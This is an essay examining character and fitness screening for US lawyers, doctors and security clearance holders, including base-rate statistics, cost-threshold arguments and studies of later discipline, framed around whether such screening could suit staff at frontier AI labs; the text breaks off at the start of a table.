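# Character Screening in Law, Medicine and Security Clearances, and Whether It Could Work for Frontier AI Staff

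## How lawyers, doctors and clearance holders are screened for character

Character screening is an official check of a person's past conduct, used to decide whether to trust them with a job or a licence. In the United States, everyone who wants to practise law goes through it. So do doctors, usually less formally, and the millions of people the government allows to see its secrets. Some staff at frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, now hold a similar kind of trust. They could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model) or weaken the safeguards that keep it from helping someone build a weapon. Should they have to pass a character test, as lawyers do?

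Whether character screening could work for frontier AI staff depends on what the existing tests consist of and whether they work. Lawyers, doctors and clearance holders answer many of the same questions about arrests, debts and alcohol use. But the people who judge the answers apply different standards and have very different powers after they have approved someone.

### Lawyers

Each American state decides who may practise law there, and the state's courts make the final decision. Every state and the District of Columbia screens applicants' character before admitting them to the bar, through a character and fitness inquiry that is required even of those who pass the bar exam. *The Folly of Expecting Evil* (Levin, 2014) describes the usual process. Near the end of law school, the applicant fills in a long questionnaire and sends supporting records. The school reports on its graduate, and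 a board of bar examiners or a separate character committee reviews the file for anything that might count against admission.

According to Jaffe and Stearns's *Free (to Seek Help) at Last*, about half of US jurisdictions use a questionnaire written by the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a non-profit that also produces most of the bar exam. The current version, *Character Report Application* (2026), has 42 questions and runs to about forty pages. Applicants list every address where they have lived for three months or more in the past ten years, and every job, including unpaid internships. They name at least six referees, none of them relatives or housemates. They must report all convictions, including those from juvenile court and those since expunged, along with arrests and speeding tickets from the past ten years. They must also report lawsuits, accusations of cheating at college,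 late tax returns, and debts more than 120 days overdue. Some law students told Levin that gathering all this took them ten to forty hours.

In the states that use its investigation service, NCBE then writes to the employers, schools and others that the applicant has named, and sends its findings, without a recommendation, to the state, which makes the decision. *A Higher Bar* (2018), an article in The Practice, Harvard Law School's magazine on the legal profession, describes the process in Massachusetts, where the board has five practising lawyers and a staff of eight. The board receives about 2,000 applications a year, and the staff query nearly half of them, mostly by emailing to ask for an explanation or a missing document. Around 15 applicants a year come in for an interview. Most of those cases end there, and a few go on to a formal hearing before the state's highest court.

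Some other states are stricter about felony convictions. According to NCBE's guide to state rules, Mississippi permanently excludes nearly everyone with a felony conviction, while Kansas and Missouri make them wait five years after the sentence ends. In Indiana, a felony counts as proof of bad character unless the applicant can rebut it. Most states have no automatic bar of this kind and look at each case.

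The character standard for bar applicants is hard to pin down. NCBE recommends requiring a record of conduct that justifies the trust of clients, courts and opponents, and a serious deficiency in honesty, diligence or reliability can be enough for refusal. *The Other Bar Hurdle* (Hudson and Gemignani, 2022) counted eleven states that had published no standards. Committees weigh old misconduct by its seriousness, how long ago it happened, the applicant's age at the time and any sign of reform since. Applicants must prove good character by clear and convincing evidence, a standard between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt", and some states settle any remaining doubt against them. Practising lawyers accused of misconduct by the bar do not have to prove good character, so the same past can make it harder to enter the profession than to stay in it.

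Candour carries more weight than almost anything else. NCBE warns on the first page of its form that hiding something often does an applicant more damage than the thing itself would have done. Levin found that a lack of candour, more than the original misconduct, is a common reason for refusal, and that applicants who show no remorse or blame others also struggle. There is a decent argument for this, since an answer on the form is fresh evidence of honesty, given when the truth could hurt the applicant, whereas a shoplifting charge at nineteen is old evidence about someone who may have changed. But committees also treat honest mistakes as lies. *Unlocking the Bar* (Cohn, Mukamal and Weisberg, 2019) found that California's bar asked applicants and their law schools different questions about criminal records. Lawyers and applicants there described "candor traps", in which someone leaves out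 an item by accident and officials treat the omission as deceit. Hudson, who represents applicants before Tennessee's board, and Gemignani go further, describing lack of candour as a catch-all reason for refusing people a board has already decided against.

State bars rarely refuse applicants outright. A former director of Connecticut's bar examining committee told Levin that the committee turned away one or two people a year, about 0.14% of applicants. Colorado refuses about one person a year, and figures from some other states run from 0.18% to 1%. These rates leave out people who withdraw when refusal looks likely, and people who never apply to law school because they expect to be refused. They also leave out conditional admissions and delayed decisions. By Hudson and Gemignani's count, 23 states can admit an applicant on conditions, for instance after a drinking problem, and Minnesota's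 board sometimes offers to delay its decision by nine to twelve months so that the applicant can build a record of good behaviour. California seals its decisions and publishes no data.

Once admitted, a lawyer who stays in one state will normally never fill in the questionnaire again. The state relies instead on complaints, which its disciplinary authorities investigate. The court can impose discipline ranging from a formal reprimand to suspension to disbarment, which ends the right to practise.

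### Doctors

American doctors also need a state licence, and the licensing laws include character requirements. New York's Education Law makes "good moral character" a condition of a medical licence, and the Texas Occupations Code uses the phrase "good professional character". A state medical board considers character along with degrees, exam results and hospital training in a single decision, and medicine has no close equivalent of the bar's character committee.

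Much of the evidence about a doctor comes from the institutions where they trained. The medical school certifies the degree and reports any probation, disciplinary action or unexplained break in study, and the training hospital makes a similar report. Applicants also answer questions about convictions, malpractice claims and action by other boards. The board can check their answers against the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database of malpractice payments and sanctions by boards and hospitals. Congress created it in 1986 to stop doctors from escaping a bad record by moving to another state. As in law, applicants must satisfy the board that they qualify, and the board generally offers a hearing before refusing a license.

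Figures on how often medical boards refuse applicants on character grounds, comparable to those for law, are hard to find. Boards tend to report refusals together with other actions, and applicants who expect a refusal have good reason to withdraw, because they would have to explain it to every other state where they apply. Medical schools are also more likely than boards to deal with a student's serious conduct problem, years before the student applies for a license.

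British medical regulation has moved away from the term "character". The General Medical Council (GMC) keeps one register for the whole United Kingdom. Under the Medical Act 1983, new doctors must satisfy its registrar that their "fitness to practise" is not impaired. The Act lists what can impair it: misconduct, poor performance, a criminal conviction or caution, ill health, weak English, or an adverse finding by another regulator. Medical schools apply a version of the test to students and can expel those who fail. Doctors from abroad provide a certificate of good standing from the regulator in the country where they last practised.

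The GMC applies the same idea throughout a career. When it brings a case against a registered doctor, it must prove the disputed facts on the balance of probabilities before an independent tribunal, which then decides whether the doctor is fit to practise now. The tribunal can set conditions on the doctor's work, suspend them for up to a year, or erase their name from the register. Doctors must also renew their licence every five years through revalidation, which draws on yearly appraisals and feedback from patients and colleagues. An American bar would review a lawyer again only after a complaint. England, Scotland, Australia, Canada and South Africa use wording similar to the GMC's for would-be lawyers, who must be "fit and proper".

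### Holders of security clearances

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see classified information, and the government can withdraw it. Soldiers, civil servants and the staff of private contractors need one if their job involves secrets. An agency, or a contractor working for one, has to put the person forward, and individuals cannot apply themselves.

The candidate fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), the *Questionnaire for National Security Positions*. It covers much of the same ground as the bar's screening, including ten years of addresses and jobs, arrests, debts, drinking and drug use. It also covers topics of little interest to the bar, including foreign relatives and friends, foreign travel and property, contact with foreign governments, and membership of violent groups. Deliberately lying on the form is a federal crime. Investigators then check police,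 court and credit records, and for the higher levels they interview the candidate and people who know them. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes a reform with three levels of investigation. The lowest is for posts with no access to secrets, the middle for access to Confidential or Secret information, and the highest for access to Top Secret information.

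The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of the government's background investigations, according to GAO, and makes 85% of clearance decisions, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025). In fiscal year 2025 it completed about 722,800 adjudications, in which an official who did not conduct the investigation reads the file and decides the case.

The adjudicator applies the thirteen guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), which took effect in 2017. Four concern loyalty (allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference and outside activities). Seven concern the candidate's private life and past (sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions and crime). The other two cover the handling of protected information and the use of computer systems. For each guideline, the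 directive lists facts that raise a concern and facts that ease it. Unpaid debts, for example, raise a concern that may ease if they came from a lost job or a medical emergency and the person has dealt with them responsibly.

The adjudicator must reach a "whole person" judgement, so in principle no single item decides the case. The nine factors to be weighed include the seriousness of the conduct, how recent it was, the person's age at the time and the chance that it will happen again. Bar committees use a similar list, but only the government's includes the potential for coercion, because a foreign intelligence service might use a hidden debt or affair to put pressure on someone. If doubt remains, the adjudicator must resolve it in favour of national security. At a contractor's hearing, the government must prove any disputed facts, and the candidate must then persuade the judge that a clearance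 is still safe to grant. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance.

The last official public count of cleared people is in the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the clearance system. It found 4,243,937 people eligible for classified information in October 2019. A later figure from the Government Accountability Office puts what the government calls its national security population at about 5.4 million people in October 2022, most of them in or working for the Defense Department.

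Refusals are harder to count, since ODNI blacked out the denial rates in its 2019 report. *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, an article by Jones for a job site that serves cleared workers, pieces together figures from other documents. In the 2021 fiscal year, DCSA's adjudicators closed 836,461 Defense Department cases and recorded 1,810 of them, or 0.22%, as denied or revoked. The total includes people who already held clearances and lesser checks, such as those for building passes, so the rate indicates only an order of magnitude. Among the intelligence agencies in 2015, the last year for which ODNI named them, the CIA denied 8.5% of initial cases, the National Security Agency 6.1%, and the FBI and State Department 0.1% each. ODNI explained part of the gap by noting that the FBI and State Department may drop a candidate at an earlier suitability check, which is not recorded as a denial.

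These numbers may be unreliable. GAO checked 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies, which ODNI uses for oversight, and found that 63% were inaccurate or incomplete. One agency had reported 839 Top Secret decisions for contractors in a quarter, but its own case records showed 142.

Financial problems appear to be the most common reason for denying a clearance. Of 486 contractor employees denied clearances in 2017, finances were a factor in 378 cases and personal conduct, which includes lying on the form, in 102. Candour matters here as it does for lawyers. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reports that denials over drug use usually involved either failing to disclose it or stating an intention to continue.

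The government can take away a clearance at any time. Agencies now find most of their reasons for doing so through continuous vetting, which runs automated record checks throughout a person's employment and covered about 4.18 million people in 2025. An agency often suspends access first, then sends a written statement of reasons. A contractor's employee has 20 days to answer, and a hearing or appeal may follow. Criminal conduct was the most common reason for suspending contractors' clearances in 2017, accounting for 39 of 114, while finances accounted for only six.

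### What the screening is for

Officials in all three systems say they screen to keep dangerous people out. Perlen, Gessler and Richards (2025), who worked on the new NCBE form, put protecting the public above every other consideration in its design. Bar examiners also cite the need to protect the courts from lawyers who would lie to a judge or bribe a witness. The clearance system exists to prevent leaks of classified information. Screening can serve these purposes only if past conduct helps predict future conduct, a premise Levin calls largely untested for lawyers.

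A second purpose is deterrence. Some people who would have abused a licence or a clearance may never apply, because they know what they would have to disclose on the form. Nobody can count them, so the size of the effect is a guess. Levin points out that the form may also put off people who would have made good lawyers.

The third purpose is reassurance. Most clients and patients cannot judge a professional's honesty, so they rely on a licence as a sign that someone has checked. In Britain, the GMC has a statutory duty to maintain public confidence in the medical profession. Screening does not seem to have reassured Americans much about their lawyers. The Practice cites Gallup polls in which only 18% of Americans rated lawyers' honesty and ethics as high or very high in 2017, and that share has never passed 30% in more than forty years. It might be lower still without the character inquiry,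 but that is a weak justification for a forty-page form. Critics suspect that the inquiry was always meant more to protect the profession's reputation and its monopoly on legal work, and bars did at times use the rules to keep out immigrants, women and suspected Communists.

Screening also gives the authorities power over the people who pass, though this gets less attention in official statements. A new lawyer has often spent three years and more than $100,000 on getting a licence that a court can take away. An engineer whose job requires a clearance will usually lose the job along with the clearance. A false answer on the questionnaire also gives the authorities a reason to act long afterwards. Hudson and Gemignani cite a Florida lawyer who lost a licence over a lack of candour in the application. This power doesn't depend on predicting anyone's conduct. The threat of losing a licence or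 clearance can work even on people whose records were spotless when they were admitted, provided that someone is watching and they believe it.

### A licence to practise and a clearance for a post

A licence belongs to the person, so a lawyer admitted in Ohio can join a firm there, change firms or practise alone without needing another character check. This is the best argument for a thorough check at the start, since the state may not get another chance before the harm is done. It also makes refusal a heavy penalty, because it excludes the applicant from a whole profession. American courts therefore give applicants some protection. In *Schware v. Board of Bar Examiners* (1957), the Supreme Court ruled that any requirement for admission must have a rational connection with the applicant's fitness to practise law.

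People who are eligible for a security clearance can see particular secrets only if their job requires it. Of the 4.2 million people eligible in 2019, almost 1.3 million had no access to classified information. Access ends when the holder leaves the job, although another agency may later accept the old investigation. The government sets the test, owns the secrets and controls the buildings and computers where people read them, so it can keep checking people after clearing them and limit what each person sees. In this respect, the staff of an AI lab are closer to clearance holders than to lawyers, because they work on one company's systems and the company can cut off their access the same day.

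## Why rare misconduct is hard to predict

Most lawyers never steal from a client, and nearly all clearance holders keep the secrets they see. This makes serious misconduct hard to predict even with a good screen, because the innocent people it flags will greatly outnumber the offenders it catches.

### A worked example

The base rate is the share of the whole group who will commit the misconduct. The hit rate is the share of future offenders whom the screen flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of everyone else whom it flags, and each of these wrongly flagged people is a false positive. A committee reviewing a flagged person also needs to know what share of flagged people would offend.

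Suppose 10,000 people apply for positions of trust and 10 of them would go on to do serious harm, a base rate of 0.1%. Suppose a screen catches 80% of those 10 and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, which is probably generous for a questionnaire about someone's past.

| | Would offend | Would not offend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 999 | 1,007 |
| Passed | 2 | 8,991 | 8,993 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

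Of the 1,007 people flagged, eight would offend. That is 0.8%, or about one in 126.

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the same answer for any group and any screen. In words, take the offenders whom the screen flags and divide by everyone whom it flags. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

$$\text{share of flagged people who would offend} = \frac{b \times h}{b \times h + (1-b) \times f}$$

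With the numbers above, this is 0.0008 divided by 0.1007, or 0.8% again.

Catching more offenders would hardly raise the share of flagged people who are offenders, since a screen that caught all ten would still flag 999 innocent people. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would help much more, raising the share to about 7%. But for a flagged person to be more likely than not an offender, the screen would have to flag fewer than eight of the 9,990 innocent applicants.

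The base rate matters just as much. If 1,000 of the 10,000 would offend, about 47% of the people the same screen flagged would be true offenders. In one study, Connecticut later disciplined 2.4% of its new lawyers, and at that rate the figure would be about 16%. So a test that does reasonably well on common misconduct, such as neglecting clients' cases, may do very badly on something as rare as espionage, and this applies to polygraphs too.

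Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, pointed out that a psychological test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. The screen in the example fails that standard because it classifies 8,999 people correctly, while an official who cleared everyone would classify 9,990 correctly. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, an article in Psychological Science, Meehl and Rosen also noticed that their colleagues tended to confuse the hit rate with the share of flagged people who are true cases. Here that would mean assuming that because the screen catches 80% of offenders, a flagged person is 80% likely to offend, which overstates the probability by a factor of 100.

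Flagged people are still eight times as likely to offend as the average applicant, and the risk among those who pass is about one in 4,500, compared with one in 1,000 among all applicants. Whether that is enough to act on depends on how serious it is to flag someone wrongly or to miss a future offender.

### Dershowitz against preventive disbarment

Alan Dershowitz, a Harvard law professor, made the base-rate argument about lawyers in a 1972 article, *Preventive Disbarment: The Numbers Are Against It*. As Levin summarises it, he expected statistics to be of little use in identifying which law students a bar would later discipline, because bars discipline so few lawyers. He was especially worried about false positives. Students refused on such a forecast would be denied a licence for misconduct they had not committed and probably never would.

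Dershowitz had set out the reasoning at greater length in a 1969 essay for The New York Review of Books, about President Nixon's proposal to jail dangerous defendants before trial. He thought acting on a prediction was neither new nor inherently wrong, because governments had long confined people for what they might do, and courts that convict people of past crimes also rely on probability. But he expected predictions of violence to be wrong far more often than trials, which convict few innocent people. It is easy to catch nearly all future offenders by locking up everybody, or to avoid every wrongful detention by locking up nobody, but hard to find a rule that catches many offenders and few others. To catch a large share of future offenders, he thought, a court would have to accept confining ten harmless people for each dangerous one.

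Dershowitz's best evidence came from comparing two trial judges in Washington, DC. The stricter judge detained 144 of 285 defendants, and 12 of those he released were charged with new offences while awaiting trial. The more lenient judge detained 46 of 226, and 16 of those he released were charged. Dershowitz concluded that the stricter judge had confined almost a hundred more people to prevent about four crimes.

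That comparison is a little unfair to the strict judge, who had more cases. If the lenient judge had handled 285 defendants at the same rates, he would have detained about 58, and about 20 of the rest would have faced new charges. On that basis the strict judge detained about 86 more people and avoided about eight charges, or roughly ten people per charge. But about 8.5% of the people he released were charged, against 8.9% of those the lenient judge released, so he would have done nearly as well by picking the extra 86 at random. The numbers are small, and the comparison assumes that the two judges saw similar defendants. Even so, the extra detentions seem to have been close to guesswork, although new charges among these defendants were almost ninety times as common as offending in the worked example.

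Refusing someone a job is much less serious than jailing them, so the argument against pre-trial detention applies only partly to hiring. Dershowitz allowed for this kind of difference, writing that society should accept fewer mistaken detentions to prevent purse-snatching than to prevent murder, and fewer still if the wait for trial was a year instead of two weeks.

### When a weak signal is enough

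The best reply to Dershowitz takes that concession and puts numbers on it. Let *p* be the probability that a particular applicant would offend, *H* the harm an offender does, and *C* the cost of excluding an innocent person. Admitting the applicant has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. Excluding them has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, because the exclusion is a mistake only if they are innocent. So exclusion is the better choice when

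$$p \times H > (1-p) \times C, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer makes *C* ten times *H*, which raises the threshold to 91%. Dershowitz's reversed version, that it is better to confine ten harmless people than to let one dangerous person go free, makes *H* ten times *C*, which lowers the threshold to 9%.

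Now suppose that one offender does a thousand times as much harm as one wrongful exclusion. The threshold is then 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%. In the worked example, flagged applicants have a 0.8% chance of offending and those who pass have a chance of about 0.02%, so the employer should refuse the first group and admit the second. Admitting everyone would let in ten offenders, for a total harm of 10,000 × *C*. Refusing all the flagged applicants causes 999 × *C* of harm through wrongful exclusions and leaves 2,000 × *C* from the two offenders the screen missed, for a total of 2,999 × *C*. The screen therefore cuts the expected loss by 70%, even though more than 99% of the people it flags would not have offended.

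This is a serious answer to Dershowitz, but it applies only within a range. With these error rates, refusing flagged applicants makes sense once *H* exceeds about 125 × *C*. Above about 4,500 × *C*, the formula implies refusing the people who passed as well. No employer could work that way, and the formula gives that result only because *C* leaves out the value of having any staff at all. When one person could do that much harm, it makes more sense to reduce what any one person can do than to look for applicants who are safe enough.

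The formula also assumes that a refusal prevents the harm, which it may not. Levin notes that three applicants in the Connecticut study dropped out when the bar asked them to attend a character hearing. All three already held or later got a licence in another state.

An employer also has milder options than refusal, each with its own *C*. Someone refused a post they trained for loses a great deal. Someone who gets the post but cannot open the most sensitive files loses much less, and someone whose work is monitored more closely may lose only some privacy. The table below assumes, for illustration, that an innocent person loses a tenth as much from limited access as from refusal, and a hundredth as much from closer monitoring. It keeps the harm at 1,000 times the loss from refusal.

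| Measure | Cost to an innocent person | Threshold | Who is above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the post | *C* | 0.1% | Flagged people only |
| Limiting access | *C*/10 | 0.01% | Everyone |
| Watching more closely | *C*/100 | 0.001% | Everyone |

Access limits and monitoring will not stop every offender, so *H* should count only the harm that the measure prevents. If monitoring prevented a quarter of the harm, the risk threshold for using it would rise to 0.004%, which is still below the risk from people who passed the screen. With harm this large, minor precautions should apply to all staff, whatever their screening result. The result matters when the harm is smaller. If an offender did only 20 times the harm of a wrongful refusal, the employer should not refuse anyone based on this screen, but it should still limit flagged people's access and monitor them more closely.

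All this depends on guesses about the values of *H* and *C*. An agency that wants to exclude people can always imagine a worse disaster. A person wrongly refused bears the whole burden of the mistake, while the benefit is spread over everyone else, and comparing the totals does not settle whether that is fair. The size of the feared harm has certainly influenced governments. In *The Preventative State*, Dershowitz described a dramatic shift after the attacks of 11 September 2001 from a "reactive state", which punishes harm after the event, to a "preventive" one.

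On these numbers, Dershowitz's conclusion still seems right for ordinary lawyers. A dishonest lawyer can ruin some clients, but refusing a licence shuts an innocent applicant out of a whole profession, so *H* is unlikely to be hundreds of times *C*. Acting on a weak signal is easier to justify for a post where one person could do exceptional damage, especially if the employer can offer the applicant other work.

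### What nobody can observe

To fill in a table like the one in the worked example, researchers would need to know who would have offended. They cannot find out, because the screen keeps some people from having the chance to offend, and some who do offend are never caught.

People rejected by a screen have no chance to show that it was wrong about them. Dershowitz thought this was the most serious danger of preventive detention, because the system's successes are visible and its errors are hidden. A psychiatrist who releases a violent patient will read about it in the newspaper, while one who confines a harmless patient will never find out. Psychiatrists therefore learn to follow the rule "When in doubt, don't let him out," he wrote in The New York Review of Books. Experience does not correct this habit, and he compared people who make these decisions to a student in an experiment by the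 psychologist Edward Thorndike, who threw darts blindfolded, never learned where they landed and never improved.

Occasionally an accident shows what people judged dangerous do when they are released. In 1966 the Supreme Court's decision in *Baxtrom v. Herold* led to the release of many mentally ill people whom psychiatrists had judged dangerous. By Dershowitz's account, follow-up studies found that very few of them did what the psychiatrists had predicted. He proposed gathering such evidence deliberately, by having judges choose whom to detain and then releasing a random half of them. He also considered releasing everyone, but worried that judges who knew this would happen would be slower to call anyone dangerous. A bar could run a version of the experiment by admitting half the applicants it meant to refuse, though it would have to justify the risk to their clients.

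Even striking cases prove little without an experiment. Illinois refused to admit Matthew Hale, a white supremacist, to the bar, largely because of his racist views and his work to spread them. A court later sentenced him to 40 years in prison for soliciting an FBI informant to kill a federal judge. Levin points out that nobody can know whether Hale would have taken a different path if Illinois had let him practise law, so the refusal may not be the success it appears to be.

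This gap in the evidence is narrow for lawyers, since state bars refuse very few applicants and researchers can follow nearly all the rest. But the few they refuse tend to have the worst records, so the evidence is thinnest for the applicants committees feel surest about. Ohio refused 47 applicants on character grounds between 1993 and 2005 but permanently barred only 12, and Levin found that some of the others later got in. They usually first had to show that they had reformed, so their later conduct would be weak evidence of how they would have behaved if admitted the first time. The gap is wider for an agency like the CIA, which refuses a larger share of applicants.

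Undetected misconduct is probably the bigger problem. Levin considers discipline the best available measure of lawyers' misconduct, but disciplinary authorities rely mostly on complaints and miss or ignore a lot. Overbilling is fairly common and hard to detect. Clients often settle malpractice claims without the lawyer being sanctioned, and the authorities may send fee disputes to mediation.

Missed offenders distort a screen's results mainly because the authorities don't miss them at random. If they did, and the ten known offenders in the worked example were only half the true number, the screen would be right about 1.6% of the people it flagged instead of 0.8%, and flagged people would still be about eight times as likely to offend as the average applicant. But lawyers who work alone or in small firms receive over 90% of all discipline, although they make up less than half the profession.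 Levin gives several reasons, including weak office support, and some of them affect who gets caught. Clients of these lawyers often have nowhere to complain except the disciplinary system, and cases against these lawyers are simpler to bring. So a trait that makes someone likely to end up in a small firm can appear to predict misconduct when it partly predicts complaints.

Levin doubts that including undetected misconduct would change the picture much. Lawyers do face discipline for overbilling and lying when they are caught, and she sees no reason to think that different facts in an applicant's past would predict the hidden cases. She accepts that nobody can test this. Her view may be too hopeful, because the people who commit hidden offences may differ from those who get caught, even if the offences are of the same kind. Someone good at hiding things can leave an arrest off the form, pass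 the screen, and later hide a theft from a client. The statistics then count that person as an honest lawyer whom the screen was right to pass.

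## Studies that follow lawyers and doctors from admission to discipline

The most direct way to test character screening is to check whether what officials knew about people when they joined a profession predicted which of them were later disciplined. Such studies are rare, and they miss misconduct that nobody reports. In *Rhode Was Right (About Character and Fitness)*, Levin (2023) counted only two published studies that compared bar application data with later discipline, one from Connecticut and one from Minnesota. There is more work on doctors, partly because some medical schools keep their students' files for decades.

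### Connecticut's lawyers

The Connecticut study is much better than the other. Levin, Zozula and Siegelman (2015), in *The Questionable Character of the Bar's Character and Fitness Inquiry*, started with everyone admitted to the Connecticut bar from 1989 to 1992. This group numbered 6,159, according to *Study of the Relationship Between Bar Admissions Data and Subsequent Lawyer Discipline*, a report on the same project for the Law School Admission Council. By 2009 the state had disciplined 152 of them (about 2.4%). The researchers compared the application forms of these lawyers with those of a random sample of the rest. They could find only 145 of the 152 files. The analysis covered those 145 and 1,198 lawyers who had never been disciplined, 1,343 in all.

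In Connecticut, an average of 10.7 years passed between a lawyer's admission and the complaint that led to a sanction. Deborah Rhode, a legal ethics scholar, argued in 1985 that the character inquiry comes "both too early and too late", because applicants have not yet felt the pressures of practice but have already paid for law school. The long delay supports her claim that it comes too early. Levin adds that the typical disciplined lawyer is a middle-aged man, often with depression, a drinking problem, or a family or financial crisis that began well after he joined the bar.

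The two groups' forms differed. The table shows the share of each group that reported each item and the change in risk the researchers attributed to that item, with the other items held constant.

| On the application form | Disciplined | Never disciplined | Change in risk of discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue credit accounts | 23.8% | 7.2% | +2.7 points |
| Criminal conviction | 5.6% | 2.1% | +1.1 points (could be chance) |
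| Mental health diagnosis or treatment | 4.1% | 1.9% | +2.2 points (weak evidence, minor discipline only) |
| Law school in the lower-ranked half | 59% | 36.8% | +1.7 points |

Disciplined lawyers were also more likely to have had their driving licence suspended (13.1%, compared with 5.4% of other lawyers), and each traffic offence listed on the form added about 0.4 percentage points to the risk of discipline. Every $1,000 of student debt added 0.04 points, so a debt of $50,000 would add about two points if the effect stayed constant. Being male added 2.5 points, nearly as much as having overdue credit accounts, though no committee would refuse applicants for being male.

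The baseline risk of discipline is 2.4%, so even the largest of these changes raises it only to about 5%. LSAC says no regulator is likely to be comfortable refusing an applicant who has a 5% chance of later discipline.

The researchers also used all the application data in one statistical model to calculate each lawyer's risk of discipline, and counted a risk above 50% as a prediction of discipline. The model predicted no discipline for all 1,198 lawyers with clean records, but it predicted discipline for only two of the 145 who were disciplined.

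Critics of the character inquiry could easily overstate this result. Because so few lawyers face discipline, almost nobody can reach an estimated risk of 50%, and the test was bound to miss nearly everyone who was later disciplined. A lower cut-off would have caught more of them but also produced many false positives. Scaled up to the full intake, a Connecticut rule refusing everyone with an overdue credit account would have turned away about 470 people, 36 of whom were later disciplined. That is about 12 wrongful refusals for each correct one, and the state would still have admitted the other 116 lawyers who were disciplined.

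The study has too few bankruptcies to show whether bankruptcy is related to discipline, although Levin suggests that it may go with a lower risk. Four of the undisciplined lawyers had declared bankruptcy before applying, and none of the 145 disciplined lawyers had. At the undisciplined lawyers' rate, only about 0.5 bankruptcies would be expected in the disciplined group, so finding none could easily be chance.

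### Careers as an explanation

Levin, Zozula and Siegelman themselves argue that some of these effects may have more to do with a lawyer's career than with character. Graduates of highly ranked law schools tend to join large firms, while graduates of lower-ranked ones more often work alone or in small practices, where most discipline occurs. Many of the lawyers sanctioned in those practices neglected cases or didn't return phone calls.

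Family income could link debt to discipline. A student from a poorer family is more likely to have an overdue credit card and a large student loan, and more likely to attend a local, lower-ranked school and then work in a small practice. If lawyers in small practices are disciplined more often, an overdue card would help predict discipline even among honest students. Levin also offers a less charitable explanation, that people who neglect their bills may go on to neglect their clients' cases.

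The Connecticut data cannot separate these explanations, because applicants filled in the forms before they had jobs as lawyers, but the severity of the discipline offers a clue. Of the 152 lawyers, 58 received severe discipline, meaning disbarment, a suspension of at least two years or something equally serious, and the other 94 received lighter sanctions such as reprimands. If the form picked up a lasting tendency to dishonesty, it should have predicted disbarment best. Instead, several items, including law school rank, were more closely linked to the lighter sanctions. None of the severely disciplined lawyers had reported a mental health problem or an addiction. With only 58 people in this group, the pattern is suggestive at most, but the form would have been very little help to a committee that wanted to keep out thieves.

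### Minnesota, Michigan and Florida

For the Minnesota study, published in 1992 in a magazine for bar examiners, Carl Baer and Margaret Corneille looked at 52 lawyers whom the state had disciplined between 1982 and 1990. According to Levin, applicants who had disclosed a troubled past were four times as likely as others to commit professional misconduct. The disciplined lawyers' files more often included references to things like being fired from a job or possible substance abuse.

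Minnesota's fourfold difference is larger than any found in Connecticut after adjustment. But Baer and Corneille did not report what share of applicants with a troubled past later faced discipline, which is what a committee needs to know. If Minnesota disciplined lawyers at about Connecticut's rate, that share would be less than 10%. The study also did not separate the effect of a troubled past from that of law school or type of practice. Corneille later wrote that it "was not conducted scientifically" and used a very small sample. Michigan's bar informally tracked its applicants and found no link between a problem history and later discipline, but this evidence is about as weak.

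Florida admits some lawyers on conditions, mostly people with a history of addiction or mental illness, and monitors them for a period. Within about ten years, it had disciplined four of the 20 lawyers it admitted this way in 1998 and six of the 24 it admitted in 1999. The combined rate is 23%, almost ten times Connecticut's.

Levin accepts that Florida's examiners may have been good at spotting risky applicants. They had looked at each person individually, which no statistical model of the form does. But the state was also watching these lawyers more closely than others, so it was more likely to notice their misconduct. Some of the discipline was for breaking the conditions themselves. One lawyer was reprimanded for missing drug-monitoring appointments even though the evidence showed he had stayed sober. Levin asked Florida for the full study, which is confidential, but did not get it, so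 outsiders cannot tell how many of the ten had harmed a client.

Grades and exam scores also predict discipline, although they have no obvious connection with character. In Connecticut, lawyers with better law school grades had a lower risk of discipline. The law professors Robert Anderson and Derek Muller argued in *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar* that California lawyers with lower bar exam scores were more likely to be disciplined over their careers. They found that the scores had only modest predictive power, and they relied on imperfect public data. Weaker exam-takers may make more mistakes, or they may work in kinds of practice that attract more complaints. In either case, disciplinary records reflect competence and circumstances as well as honesty, which limits how well any character test could predict discipline.

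### Medical school files

Since 1995 the medical school at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had asked teachers to report any student whose professional behaviour fell short, and repeated reports could put a student on probation. Nobody knew whether such behaviour was related to students' later conduct as doctors, so Maxine Papadakis and her UCSF colleagues set out to study it.

*Unprofessional Behavior in Medical School Is Associated with Subsequent Disciplinary Action* (2004) compared the student files of 70 UCSF graduates whom California's medical board had disciplined between 1990 and 2000 with those of 200 other graduates of similar age and specialty. This is a case-control study, which starts with people who already have the outcome and checks whether their past differed from that of similar people without it. The method suits rare events, since following all 6,330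 graduates from the classes of 1943 to 1989 would have meant reading thousands of files to learn about 70 people.

The researchers copied out every critical remark about a student's conduct, and two deans rated how serious the remarks were without knowing who had later been disciplined. Remarks such as "resistant to accepting feedback" were above the threshold for seriousness, but a passing comment about immaturity was not. Of the disciplined doctors, 38% had remarks above the threshold, compared with 19% of the controls.

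Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues (2005) repeated the exercise in *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School*. They compared the files of 235 graduates of three medical schools whom one of 40 state boards had disciplined with those of 469 controls, matched by school and year of graduation. Their result is now the standard evidence that bad behaviour at medical school predicts later discipline.

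| | Disciplined | Not disciplined |
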